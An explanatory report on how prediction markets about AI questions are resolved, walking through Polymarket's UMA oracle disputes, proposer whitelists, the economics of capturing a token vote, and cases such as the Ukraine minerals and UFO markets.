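# Resolution Disputes and Oracle Manipulation in Prediction Markets on AI

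## How a prediction market decides who is paid

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events such as elections, football matches, interest rates and developments in artificial intelligence. Contracts on AI cover questions such as when a company will release its next model, whose model will top a ranking at the end of the month, and what a laboratory will be worth when it goes public. Journalists and researchers quote the prices as forecasts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trading on platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket exceeds $1 billion on some days. AI accounts for a small share of this trading. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed $23.7 billion of purchases on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026 and found that only about 1 percent of the money went into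 technology questions of any kind.

In every prediction market, a person or procedure declares the outcome, and traders are paid according to that declaration. The declaration usually matches what happened. When it doesn't, traders who were right about the event lose their stakes, and anyone who read the price as a forecast of the event was actually reading a forecast of the declaration.

### The one-dollar contract

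In the basic contract, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a No share does the reverse. On Polymarket, one trader might offer 60 cents for Yes while another offers 40 cents for No. Polymarket explains that its system converts their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share. One of these shares will eventually pay the whole dollar, and either trader can sell before then. Polymarket does not set the prices.

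A trader who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance expects a Yes share to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to profit by buying it at 60 cents. Traders who agree buy, traders who think the chance is lower sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. This is why people often read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows that a market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. It assumes that traders care only about their expected winnings, so they stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, $100 buys about 300 Yes shares but only about 150 No shares. If all traders are equally rich, the market balances only when twice as many of them buy No as buy Yes. A third of the traders must then put the chance above 33 percent and the rest below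 it, but the price doesn't reveal how far above or below. Their average belief could lie anywhere from roughly 11 to 55 percent.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a special case, and an extreme one. Suppose instead that each extra dollar matters less to a trader the richer the trader already is (formally, that utility is the logarithm of wealth). A trader with wealth *y*, who puts the chance at *q* and faces a price *π*, then buys

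*x* = *y*(*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*))

shares, where a negative *x* means a sale. Demand grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales have to cancel out, and if wealth has nothing to do with opinion, they cancel only when *π* equals the average of all the *q*'s. If the rich lean one way, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth. For other plausible attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the price typically stays within a percentage point of the average belief, provided beliefs are not too spread out. The gaps are widest for prices close to zero or to a dollar.

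The average belief can be mistaken, and the error again looks largest at extreme prices. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared what Polymarket buyers paid with what their shares returned. Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents on the dollar, which suggests that traders overpay for long shots. But the loss is within the margin of error, and it becomes a 4 percent gain when related contracts are grouped by event and each event counts once. The result in the technology category also depended on the weighting. Readers therefore can't correct a 4-cent price on an AI milestone by a fixed factor, though it deserves less trust than a 40-cent price.

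The percentage Polymarket displays is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, or the last trade if the two are more than 10 cents apart, so it can differ from the price a trader would pay. For example, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, about the company that makes the Claude models, showed 7 percent for a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A Yes share cost 11.1 cents and a No share 96.8 cents. Buying No at 96.8 cents amounts to selling Yes at 3.2 cents, so the 7 percent was the middle of a range from about 3 to about 11. Traders had spent some $52,000 on the contract.

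### Title, criteria, source and resolver

In an invented example, a laboratory called Tarn is about to release a new model, and a platform lists a market with the title "Will Tarn release its next flagship model by June 30?" Below the title, in smaller type, are the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes. They require that the general public have access to a model named Tarn 5, without an invitation or a waiting list, by the end of June 30. A model with any other name does not count. The criteria also name a resolution source, the evidence used to settle the question, which here is Tarn's official announcements. The resolver is the person, company, group of voters or program that applies the criteria to the evidence. The resolver's decision is called the resolution, and it determines who gets the dollar.

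A market's title appears in headlines and screenshots, but it has no authority over the outcome. Polymarket warns traders that the title only describes the question and that the rules determine how the market resolves. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract and lets them override any conflicting background text.

People also confuse the source with the resolver, since both seem to supply the answer. On Kalshi, a "source agency", such as a statistics bureau, publishes a figure, and the exchange decides what the figure means for the contract. The distinction matters when the source is wrong, late or no longer available. Metaculus points out that some questions are about whatever a named source publishes, while others use the source as a stand-in for the truth, and concedes that readers often cannot tell which kind they are reading. For example, a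 market on who has "the best model" may name the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking built from users' blind votes between two answers. The criteria should make clear whether the market is about the leaderboard or the quality of the models, but they do not always do so.

### Who resolves on each platform

Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, resolves its own markets. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that after a contract expires, the exchange applies the contract's terms to the source agency's data. This takes from one hour to more than twelve. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) also provides for an Outcome Review Committee.

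Polymarket runs on a blockchain, where automatic contracts hold the traders' money. Those contracts have no direct access to outside facts, such as whether a company has released a model, so they rely on an oracle, a system that reports such facts to a blockchain. For most questions the oracle is a protocol called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. A question that draws repeated challenges goes to a vote of people who hold UMA's tokens. For markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall, a price feed replaces this process and settles them automatically.

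On Manifold, people trade with play money, and anyone can open a market. Whoever opens a market also resolves it. James, one of the founders, advertised this as a difference from older platforms, which insisted on objective criteria. Moderators step in when a creator has disappeared or has plainly got the answer wrong. If the creator is absent and the wording is unclear, Manifold asks for three moderators to agree on one reading. Otherwise, they cancel the market.

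Metaculus belongs with these markets, although nobody trades there. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They enter probabilities and receive scores for accuracy, and the headline number is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Only administrators can resolve a question, although they hand the decision on a few important ones to named individuals. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. In both cases nobody receives a score.

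### Wrong resolutions and criteria mismatches

Liu and colleagues observe that on platforms where a vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, and the mechanism contains no independent check on it. In that sense, the resolver cannot be wrong. Calling a resolution wrong requires a standard outside the resolver, and the natural one is the market's own written rules, so a wrong resolution is one that contradicts them.

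In the Tarn example, the laboratory opens Tarn 5 to 300 invited testers on June 28 and to the public on July 9. The resolver, impressed by news coverage of the preview, declares Yes. The criteria required access without an invitation, so the resolution is wrong, and holders of No shares have lost money they were owed.

Liu and colleagues describe a March 2025 Polymarket market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed resolving the market to Yes. Others challenged the proposal, and Yes still became the final outcome.

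A criteria mismatch is a different failure. Suppose Tarn releases its flagship to everybody on June 20, but under a new name, Tarn Nova. The resolver declares No because only a model named Tarn 5 meets the criteria. The market pays out as if the event in the title had not happened, even though it did. The resolver applied the rules correctly, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the question. A trader who had read the rules closely might have made a profit.

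The second failure is more dangerous for someone who only wants a forecast, because nothing about the market looks wrong and there may be no dispute or complaint. In the last week of June, a price of 2 cents would have been an excellent forecast of the resolution but useless to a reader who wanted to know whether Tarn had released a new flagship.

Some contested outcomes fit neither label. Manifold lets its moderators reverse a creator's decision when everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria, but tells them to let it stand if it can be defended, "even if poorly". Many disputes over AI questions will probably be of this second kind, because words such as "release" or "best" can reasonably be read in two ways.

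### Three kinds of misconduct

Complaints about "manipulation" mix up three things, which do quite different damage to a forecast.

A price manipulator trades to move the market price. An investor in Tarn might buy Yes shares to raise the price from 40 to 60 percent, hoping for a good headline. This does not change the outcome, and other traders can profit by selling to the manipulator, which ought to push the price back, though perhaps not all the way. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets in which researchers bet Yes in some and No in others. Average prices stayed higher in the first group throughout. Manifold's stakes are mostly play money, so the result may not hold for a market with millions of dollars in it.

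Manipulating a resolution means corrupting the decision itself, by capturing the vote, misleading the resolver or tampering with the source. Accurate prices don't prevent this and even help the attacker because, as Liu and colleagues explain, shares in the losing answer cost almost nothing once the true answer is obvious. An attacker who buys them at 2 cents and gets the wrong outcome declared collects a dollar on each, fifty times the purchase price, at the expense of traders who held the correct answer.

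The third kind is trading on inside knowledge, as when a Tarn engineer who has seen the launch calendar buys Yes. KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets on Katie Zacharia, who was chosen for the job. Such trading is unfair to the people on the other side of the bet. But it pushes the price towards the truth, and the market may still resolve correctly, so a reader of the forecast can end up better informed.

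One person may be able to do more than one of these things. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* bar trading by employees of the source agency, anyone with material non-public information about the contract, and anyone able to influence its outcome. The engineer with the calendar only knows the answer, while a Tarn executive who holds No shares could change it by postponing the launch to July 1. No would then be the correct resolution.

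### Before using the number

Suppose a newspaper reports that "markets give Tarn a 70 percent chance of a new flagship by July". This means that traders were paying about 70 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the market's resolver declares that a model named Tarn 5 met a specific list of conditions. To learn what the price implies about AI, a reader has to read the market's criteria, including the deadline and the source, and any clarifications that the platform added after trading began. If the criteria describe a narrower or different event than the newspaper reported, the 70 percent applies to the event in the criteria.

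The reader also needs to know who resolves the question, how much money is in the market, how wide the gap is between bids and offers, and what happens if there is no clear answer. Metaculus does not score annulled questions, so its forecasters can ignore the possibility of annulment. According to Polymarket, a two-sided market on its platform can end in a split payout, with each side receiving part of the dollar, so traders there have to allow for this in the price. Two platforms may therefore show 55 and 70 percent under the same title even if their users agree about Tarn.

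## Following a disputed market through UMA

For most Polymarket questions, somebody proposes the right answer to UMA, nobody objects within two hours, and the market pays out. The rest of the procedure applies only when somebody objects, and two objections are enough to trigger nearly all of it in the invented Tarn market.

### From the request to the second dispute

Polymarket asks UMA for a market's outcome long before the outcome is known. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), Polymarket sends the request, which includes the market's rules, as soon as it creates the market. The request then stays open until somebody proposes an answer. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the process from blockchain records and finds that, on all but the oldest contracts, the median wait for a first proposal was between two and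 nine days. Much of that time may have passed before the event happened, so the wait doesn't show that UMA is slow.

Suppose that on June 28, when Tarn lets in its 300 invited testers, a proposer answers Yes. The proposer has to post a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket. If nobody objects in time, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who answers wrongly or too soon loses the whole bond.

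Tarn's criteria require access without an invitation, so a trader who holds No shares posts a matching $750 bond and disputes the answer. After this first dispute, Polymarket's contract abandons the disputed request and sends UMA a new one about the same question. By Nechepurenko's count, a new proposal follows after a median of 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the contract version. If nobody disputes the new answer within two hours, the market resolves, and the dispute may have delayed it by only a few hours.

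In the Tarn market, nobody proposes again until July 1, after the deadline has passed, when a second proposer answers No. A trader who holds many Yes shares and maintains that the preview was a release posts another $750 to dispute this answer too. The market now goes to UMA's token holders.

### Four possible answers

Voters can choose among four answers, only three of which pay out. The first two are Yes and No. The third, "unknown" or "50–50", makes every Yes or No share worth 50 cents and is meant for questions that have no answer. ChainSecurity's *UMA Sports Oracle*, an audit of a related Polymarket contract, gives the example of a cancelled game.

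The fourth answer is "too early", which pays nobody and sends the market back for another request. On June 28 it was the correct response to the proposal of Yes. It would also have been correct for a proposal of No, because Tarn still had two days to open the model to the public.

Nechepurenko found that 75 of the 185,550 questions Polymarket had set up by the end of November 2025 had been reset at least twice, including one that had been reset four times.

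### The vote

Before the vote, there is a debate lasting 24 to 48 hours, when anyone can post evidence and arguments in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. Polymarket also expects voters to consider any clarification it has added to the rules.

The vote takes two days. In the first 24 hours, each voter submits a hash of their choice, a code that conceals it. In the second 24 hours, voters publish their choices, and the system checks them against the hashes. The secrecy keeps late voters from copying early ones, although they can still get a fair idea of others' views from the Discord debate. Polymarket Guide, a community handbook, adds that voters can change a hidden vote any number of times on the first day, and that unrevealed votes don't count. Only one round runs at a time, so a new dispute may have to wait up to 48 hours.

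Each voter's influence is proportional to the number of UMA tokens they have staked (locked up in the voting system). UMA sets no minimum stake.

UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives two conditions for a valid result from the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), UMA's voting system. Holders must vote with at least 5 million tokens, and 65 percent of all staked tokens must back the same answer. The 65 percent applies to everything staked, including tokens whose owners don't vote, so if holders have staked 10 million tokens, 6.5 million must back the same answer. Once the total staked exceeds about 7.7 million, any result that meets the second condition also meets the first. The rule used to be looser. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the system, described a rule that required a quorum and agreement among more than half of the votes.

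A vote that misses either condition rolls over into the next round. After four such failures, the system can delete it. UMA intended this partly as a defence against spam, since voters can get rid of pointless requests by ignoring them.

Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, forfeits 0.1 percent of their stake. The forfeited tokens go to the voters on the winning side in proportion to their stakes. A winning voter with stake *s* therefore receives

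0.001 × *W* × *s* / *C*

where *W* is the total stake of those who voted wrongly or not at all, and *C* is the total stake on the winning side. Suppose that holders of 8 million of the 10 million staked tokens vote No on Tarn. The other 2 million tokens lose 2,000 between them. A holder of 100,000 tokens gains 25 by voting No and loses 100 by voting Yes or staying away.

These are small sums. Stakers also earn a steady income in new tokens whether they vote or not, and UMA set the penalty to roughly cancel that income for someone who missed every vote or got every one wrong.

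A vote is "wrong" if it differs from the result. UMA calls this system a Schelling point mechanism, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot coordinate will tend to pick the answer they expect others to pick. That answer should be the true one when the facts are plain. But if the dispute is over whether a preview for 300 testers counts as a release, a voter who wants to avoid the penalty also has to guess how the largest holders read the rules.

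### Payout, and trading in the meantime

Once the voters choose No, Polymarket's contract reads the result and records a payout for the No shares. The proposer who answered Yes on June 28 and the trader who disputed the No answer on July 1 have each lost $750.

Polymarket says a disputed resolution takes four to six days in total. Nechepurenko measured the time from the second dispute to settlement and found medians between 2.8 and 3.7 days.

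Administrators of Polymarket's contract can also pause a market, reset it or, after a safety period, resolve it by hand. They seem to intervene rarely. Nechepurenko counted 17 events in which somebody paused or flagged a question, and ten other administrative events, up to the end of November 2025. UMA has its own emergency route, which bypasses the vote if the voting system breaks down.

Trading continues throughout the dispute because Polymarket closes a market only when it resolves. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified 2,358 disputed markets in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* and found trades in 2,347 of them within 24 hours of the first dispute. The median gap between the dispute and the next trade was one hour, and trading was heaviest around the seventh hour. A dispute alone doesn't establish that anything was wrong, although the paper labels these markets "wrong cases". In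 the Tarn market, someone who buys No at 90 cents on July 2 is betting almost entirely on how the voters will decide, since nothing Tarn does after the deadline can change the correct answer.

### Who may propose

Until the summer of 2025, anyone with $750 could propose an answer. That July, Poettcker (2025) asked UMA's token holders in *UMIP-189* to approve ManagedOptimisticOracleV2, a new contract that Polymarket would manage. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that the measure passed on August 6. Enforcement began on September 5.

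Under the new contract, a request can have a whitelist of the blockchain addresses that may propose an answer. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, maintains the default list. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, more than 95 percent of them accurate, before it can join. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, the original conditions were stricter, at more than 20 proposals in three months with 95 percent accuracy. By November 2025 the list held 177 addresses.

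Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* says that most markets now accept proposals only from listed addresses, but Polymarket still tells its users that anyone can propose. Nechepurenko noticed this conflict but did not resolve it, because blockchain records do not show which past requests enforced a whitelist. UMA's *Proposing Programmatically* names a function that returns a request's whitelist and shows whether it is enforced, so a particular market is easy to check.

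UMA reports that in the first month of enforcement, incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent. These are the operator's own figures for a single month, but Nechepurenko's counts also show a lower dispute rate under the managed oracle. Up to the end of November 2025, traders disputed 0.26 percent of proposals (144 of 55,132) on the contract version that uses it, compared with between 0.8 and 2.6 percent on the three versions that used its predecessor. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the whitelist, because the versions served different periods and different kinds of market. A larger share of easy questions, such as those about football scores, would lower the rate even if the same people made the proposals.

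A few addresses make most of the proposals. In November 2025, one address made 45 percent of the proposals on that version, and the top five made 71 percent. Polymarket Guide assumes that many of the listed addresses belong to bots and that both Risk Labs and Polymarket have employees on the list. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and one owner may control several addresses. Disputes came from a wider group, with 39 addresses raising the 64 disputes that month.

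Where a market enforces the whitelist, an outsider can no longer propose a false answer and hope that nobody disputes it within two hours. The whitelist doesn't change the later stages, in which anyone can dispute an answer and UMA's token holders decide the outcome if it goes to a vote. An outsider willing to risk $750 twice can therefore still force a vote on a correct answer.

### How often disputes happen

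*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counts disputes on Polymarket by searching the platform's own market records for the status "disputed". Nechepurenko has also counted Polymarket disputes, as have Jia and colleagues, but the studies count different things over different periods.

| Study | Data up to | Disputes | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
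| Wen and colleagues | 27 October 2025 | 558 disputed records | 140,582 market records | 0.4% |
| Nechepurenko | 30 November 2025 | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Jia and colleagues, by market | 1 September 2026 | 2,358 disputed markets | markets settled through UMA | under 1% |
| Jia and colleagues, by event | 1 September 2026 | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.2% |

Some of the spread has simple causes. A market disputed twice counts twice in a total of disputes but once in a total of disputed markets. The 558 is probably too low, because Wen and colleagues relied on Polymarket's published records, and Nechepurenko could match only 56 percent of the questions on the blockchain to such records. The 2,358 may be out of date, because the accompanying discussion of platform activity stops around February 2026.

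Subtracting Nechepurenko's totals from the later ones gives a rough estimate of 2,700 disputes among nearly 2 million proposals in the nine months after November 2025, or about one in 700. This assumes that both studies count the same contracts, which may not be exactly true. If they do, disputes have become much rarer per proposal, even though those nine months produced more of them than all the years before.

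Wen and colleagues put the trading volume of the disputed markets they studied at about $972 million. The money at stake when a dispute begins is normally far smaller, because volume counts a share every time it changes hands. A few famous cases also account for much of the total. One market, on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, had more than $200 million in volume, over a fifth of the total if Wen and colleagues included it.

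### What the disputes are about

A dispute shows that somebody was willing to stake $750 against an answer. To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of UMA's votes from before June 2026 and sorted them by result:

| Result | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.1% |

In more than half of the cases, then, the voters found that the proposer had answered too soon. Liu and colleagues regard these as routine corrections. The proposer may even have had the right answer, for example by proposing No on June 29 for a model that Tarn releases in July. Haste is a more likely explanation than fraud, because the reward goes to whoever proposes successfully, and anyone who waits may lose it to a rival. UMA said it introduced the whitelist because of premature and careless proposals.

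Many of these votes probably did not determine any payout. Polymarket says a market goes to a vote only after a second dispute, and Nechepurenko found just 253 disputes of a replacement request, about one in six of the total. That is far too few to account for 3,323 votes, even allowing for the later end date. But UMA says every dispute goes to its voters. Both accounts can be true if voters also rule on the abandoned first request, to settle who loses the bond, while the market relies on the new one.

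So a dispute is weak evidence of manipulation. But the figures can't be used to measure how common manipulation is, because Liu and colleagues classified votes by outcome, and a captured vote would appear as an ordinary Yes or No. The table also doesn't show whether a Yes upheld or overruled the proposer. A premature proposal can still do damage if it gets through. The wrong resolution of the Ukraine minerals market began with one.

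### Disputes over AI markets

None of these studies reports how many disputes concern AI. Wen and colleagues sorted their disputes by subject but discuss only the three largest groups: sports (31.5 percent), politics (20.4 percent) and crypto (16.7 percent). The number for AI is probably small. Technology accounts for about 1 percent of the money on Polymarket. If its share of disputes were the same, it would account for five or six of the 558, too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

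A market's subject seems to affect how likely it is to be disputed. Jia and colleagues count nearly eight times as many sports markets as political ones, yet in Wen and colleagues' data, political markets produced about two thirds as many disputes as sports markets. That would make a political market roughly five times as likely to end in a dispute. The estimate is crude because the two datasets cover different periods, and sports markets may have multiplied in between. But it makes sense that political markets would be disputed more often, because a match normally ends with an official score, while a political question may depend on whether a statement counts as an agreement.

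Requests to resolve AI markets can be simple or complex. When UMA announced the whitelist, it used "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as its example of a complex request and who won an election as its example of a simple one. A market that settles on whichever model is first on a named leaderboard at noon on August 31 should be closer to the simple kind, like a market on a football match, as long as the leaderboard is online then.

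## Testing whether a token vote can be captured

When a disputed market reaches UMA's token holders, whoever controls 65 percent of the staked tokens decides who gets paid. The vote is economically secure if gaining that control would cost at least as much as an attacker would earn from a false outcome. Anyone can roughly check this using the token's price, the number of tokens staked and the amount of money in the market.

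UMA designed its oracle around a version of this condition. In an early description of the token, UMA promised to keep the price of 51 percent of all tokens above the profit from corrupting a vote. If necessary, it would charge fees to the contracts that used the oracle and buy tokens with the money. But it measured the possible profit by the collateral in UMA's own financial contracts. Polymarket holds its traders' money elsewhere, so that measure would exclude even a very large bet there.

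Liu and colleagues apply the condition to each market separately. Let *π* be the most that anyone could gain from a false outcome, *W* the value of the stake behind the vote, and *α* the fraction of that stake needed to decide the result, which is 0.65 for UMA. The market is secure if

*αW* ≥ *π*.

The left side is the value of the attacker's tokens, so the formula assumes that a successful attacker loses all of them, which UMA's rules don't guarantee.

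### What a false outcome would earn

Suppose Tarn has plainly missed its deadline on July 1, and Yes shares trade at 3 cents. An attacker buys 2 million of them for $60,000 and disputes each proposal to resolve the market to No until the question goes to a vote. If the voters choose No, the attacker loses the $60,000 and two $750 bonds. If they choose Yes, the shares pay $2 million, a profit of $1.94 million.

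That profit comes from holders of No shares. Every Yes share has a matching No share, so an attacker can't collect more than a dollar for each pair. Liu and colleagues therefore use a market's open interest, the total value of positions still awaiting payment, as the upper limit on the gain. A real attacker would probably earn less, since an order for 2 million shares would push the price above 3 cents. But the limit can rise during the dispute, because new trades can add pairs.

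Trading volume overstates the money at stake, but some disputed markets are still very large compared with the total value of UMA tokens. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes one from June 2026. If only a tenth of that $345 million was still at stake when the dispute began, that amount was more than all the UMA tokens in circulation were worth two months later.

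### What the decisive stake costs

A UMA token cost 33 cents on August 12, 2026, which made all the tokens in circulation worth about $30 million (Walen, 2026, *UMA (UMA) Price Reaches $0.33*). The number staked changes over time. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives a typical turnout of 18 to 20 million tokens before the current system began in 2023, and reports of a vote in March 2025 also imply about 20 million. If about 20 million are still staked, the decisive 65 percent is 13 million tokens, worth $4.3 million. An attacker who held them, won $1.94 million on Tarn and then saw the tokens become worthless would lose about $2.35 million overall.

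An attacker starting with no tokens would need many more, because newly staked tokens enlarge the total. If other people had 20 million tokens staked, the attacker would have to stake 37 million to hold 65 percent, which would cost $12.3 million. That is about two fifths of the tokens in circulation and more than four days of total UMA trading, so the purchase would drive up the price. The $4.3 million applies to someone who already has the tokens or can buy out or bribe those who do.

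Everything then depends on what the tokens are worth after the attack. UMA has always assumed that a corrupted vote would send the price to zero, and calls this loss the "cost of corruption". But its FAQ concedes that this is "probably not entirely true" and that attackers could likely sell their tokens for something. To make that harder, UMA makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw, by which time the price should have reacted. Let *N* be the number of tokens, *p* their price and *d* the fraction of their value that the attacker loses. An attack with a gain of *G* pays if

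*G* > *N* × *p* × *d*.

For Tarn, the break-even value of *d* is about 45 percent. If the attacker can resell the 13 million tokens at 20 cents each, they lose $1.69 million on the tokens but still make $250,000 overall. How far the price would actually fall is unknown.

Low participation lowers the cost further. If holders had staked only 10 million tokens, an attacker could decide the vote with 6.5 million, which would cost $2.1 million, barely more than the attack on Tarn would earn. When people who have already staked abstain, the cost rises, because their tokens still count towards the total. For the same reason, a holder of slightly more than 35 percent of the staked tokens can't choose the outcome but can stop the vote from reaching one.

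The penalty for voting wrongly hardly matters at this scale. If the attack fails, the attacker loses 0.1 percent of the stake, or 13,000 tokens worth about $4,300. If it succeeds, the attacker loses nothing and collects the honest voters' penalties.

The same tokens can also vote on every market in a round. Three attacks like the one on Tarn would earn $5.8 million, more than the 13 million tokens are worth, so an attacker could profit even if the token price fell to zero. A market that passes the test alone may therefore fail it when tested together with the other markets in its round.

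Liu and colleagues ran the single-market test on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the open interest, token price and stakes at the time of each dispute. In 24 of them (0.8 percent), the possible gain exceeded the full value of the decisive stake. The number of vulnerable markets may be higher, because the test assumes the attacker's tokens would lose all their value and ignores attacks on several markets at once.

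Most AI markets would pass a test that compares the money at stake with the cost of buying enough tokens to control the vote. Traders had spent about $52,000 on the contract on Anthropic's valuation, and nobody would buy millions of dollars' worth of tokens to steal that. A much smaller prize could tempt someone who already owns the tokens for other reasons, and the best-known case of alleged capture looks more like this than like someone buying tokens to control a vote.

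### The Ukraine minerals market

A $7 million market on whether Ukraine and the United States would agree to a mineral deal before April 2025 resolved to Yes without a qualifying agreement. UMA's token holders voted for Yes after a challenge, and the resolution became final on March 25, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. The correct answer was "too early" because six days remained before the deadline.

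Suspicion fell on a whale, a holder with enough tokens to sway a vote. CryptoSlate repeats a report by the crypto news service Wu Blockchain that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, roughly 25 percent of the votes. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol*, a page of news summaries, gives a different figure for what appears to be the same market. It reports that a holder called BornTooLate.eth had gathered over 1.3 million tokens for the attack, and that nobody seems to have made much money.

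Even the larger figure is far short of 65 percent, so "a whale flipped the market" is at best an incomplete account. If 20 million tokens took part, holders of at least 8 million other tokens must also have voted Yes. They may have thought a deal was close enough, had bets of their own, or followed the whale to avoid the penalty. Neither report explains their votes.

The sums don't suggest that somebody bought the vote for this one bet either. 0xngmi, the pseudonymous founder of the data site DefiLlama, calculated at the time that 51 percent of UMA's tokens cost $63 million, while Polymarket held $120 million of its users' money. At that valuation, 5 million tokens were worth about $7 million (assuming about as many were in circulation as in 2026), as much as the entire trading volume of the minerals market. 0xngmi's comparison overstates the incentive to buy a majority, because nobody could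 have captured all $120 million in a single vote. But by August 2026, 51 percent of the tokens were worth only about $15 million.

Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" and promised new systems and monitoring to prevent a repeat. It also said the market had resolved according to protocol and that it would not reimburse anyone, so the people who had correctly bet on No lost their money. UMA confirmed that both teams were reviewing the case and said they were working to improve the "user experience".

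In another case, however, Polymarket announced that UMA had got a resolution wrong and refunded traders, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an article in the financial magazine Barron's. A trader therefore can't assume either that a captured vote will determine who is finally paid or that Polymarket will step in.

### Voters with bets on the outcome

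In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Barron's each used public blockchain data to look for UMA voters who had bet on the markets they were judging. The Journal published its findings in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) gives the main figures. At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

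The 60 percent is the least worrying of these numbers, because a voter can have a Polymarket account without betting on the disputed market.

Barron's found conflicts more often than the Journal did. Devor reviewed a random sample of 50 markets that UMA's voters had resolved over four months, using an AI coding tool to query the data. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and each time the vote matched the bet. Even with such a small sample, the margin of error runs from about 58 to 83 percent, so chance can't explain the gap between this result and the Journal's one in five. The two teams probably covered different periods or linked wallets to accounts differently.

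Matching votes and bets don't prove that the bets decided the votes. Someone who reads the rules of the Tarn market and concludes that No is correct might reasonably buy No and then vote No. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, made a different defence to Barron's, saying that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Subtracting the conflicted voters' stake from the winning side tests this claim in any given market. If the remainder still reaches 65 percent of everything staked, their votes were not needed.

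That check misses voters who influence other people. Barron's followed a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had said they had talked, but Chinese state media had not confirmed it. On March 29, a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the price of Yes climbed as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No. Two voters with money on No had voted No, but Polymarket's statement seems to have mattered far more than either of their votes.

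The penalties for wrong votes are too small to support Polymarket's claim to Barron's that they give voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. A voter with 100,000 tokens loses about $33 for a wrong vote at August's price. If that voter also has $10,000 riding on the false answer, voting for it is worthwhile once the vote has a 1 in 300 chance of being decisive. For most small holders the chance may well be lower than that, which protects the outcome better than the penalty does. A voter with 10 percent of the stake is decisive much more often and would lose only about $660.

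DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets accounted for roughly half of the UMA tokens that had voted on Polymarket disputes. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people may be smaller still. If ten wallets hold just over half of the votes, their owners can reach 65 percent without buying any tokens if voters with just under 15 percent join them.

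UMA's defenders can reply that the people who trade in a market know it best. A voter known as Scout, whom the voting group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them. Scout told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Lambur had earlier told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion", but UMA's rules count a suspected voter's tokens like anyone else's.

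### The UFO and NASCAR disputes

Traders often allege capture on weaker evidence. In December 2025, a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files that year resolved to Yes after two disputes and a token vote. For its article *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*, CryptoSlate searched government sites and found no new declassification order, only some Pentagon imagery that did not meet the market's rules. It also found that a trader had placed a $615,000 order for Yes at 99.8 cents about ten hours before the resolution.

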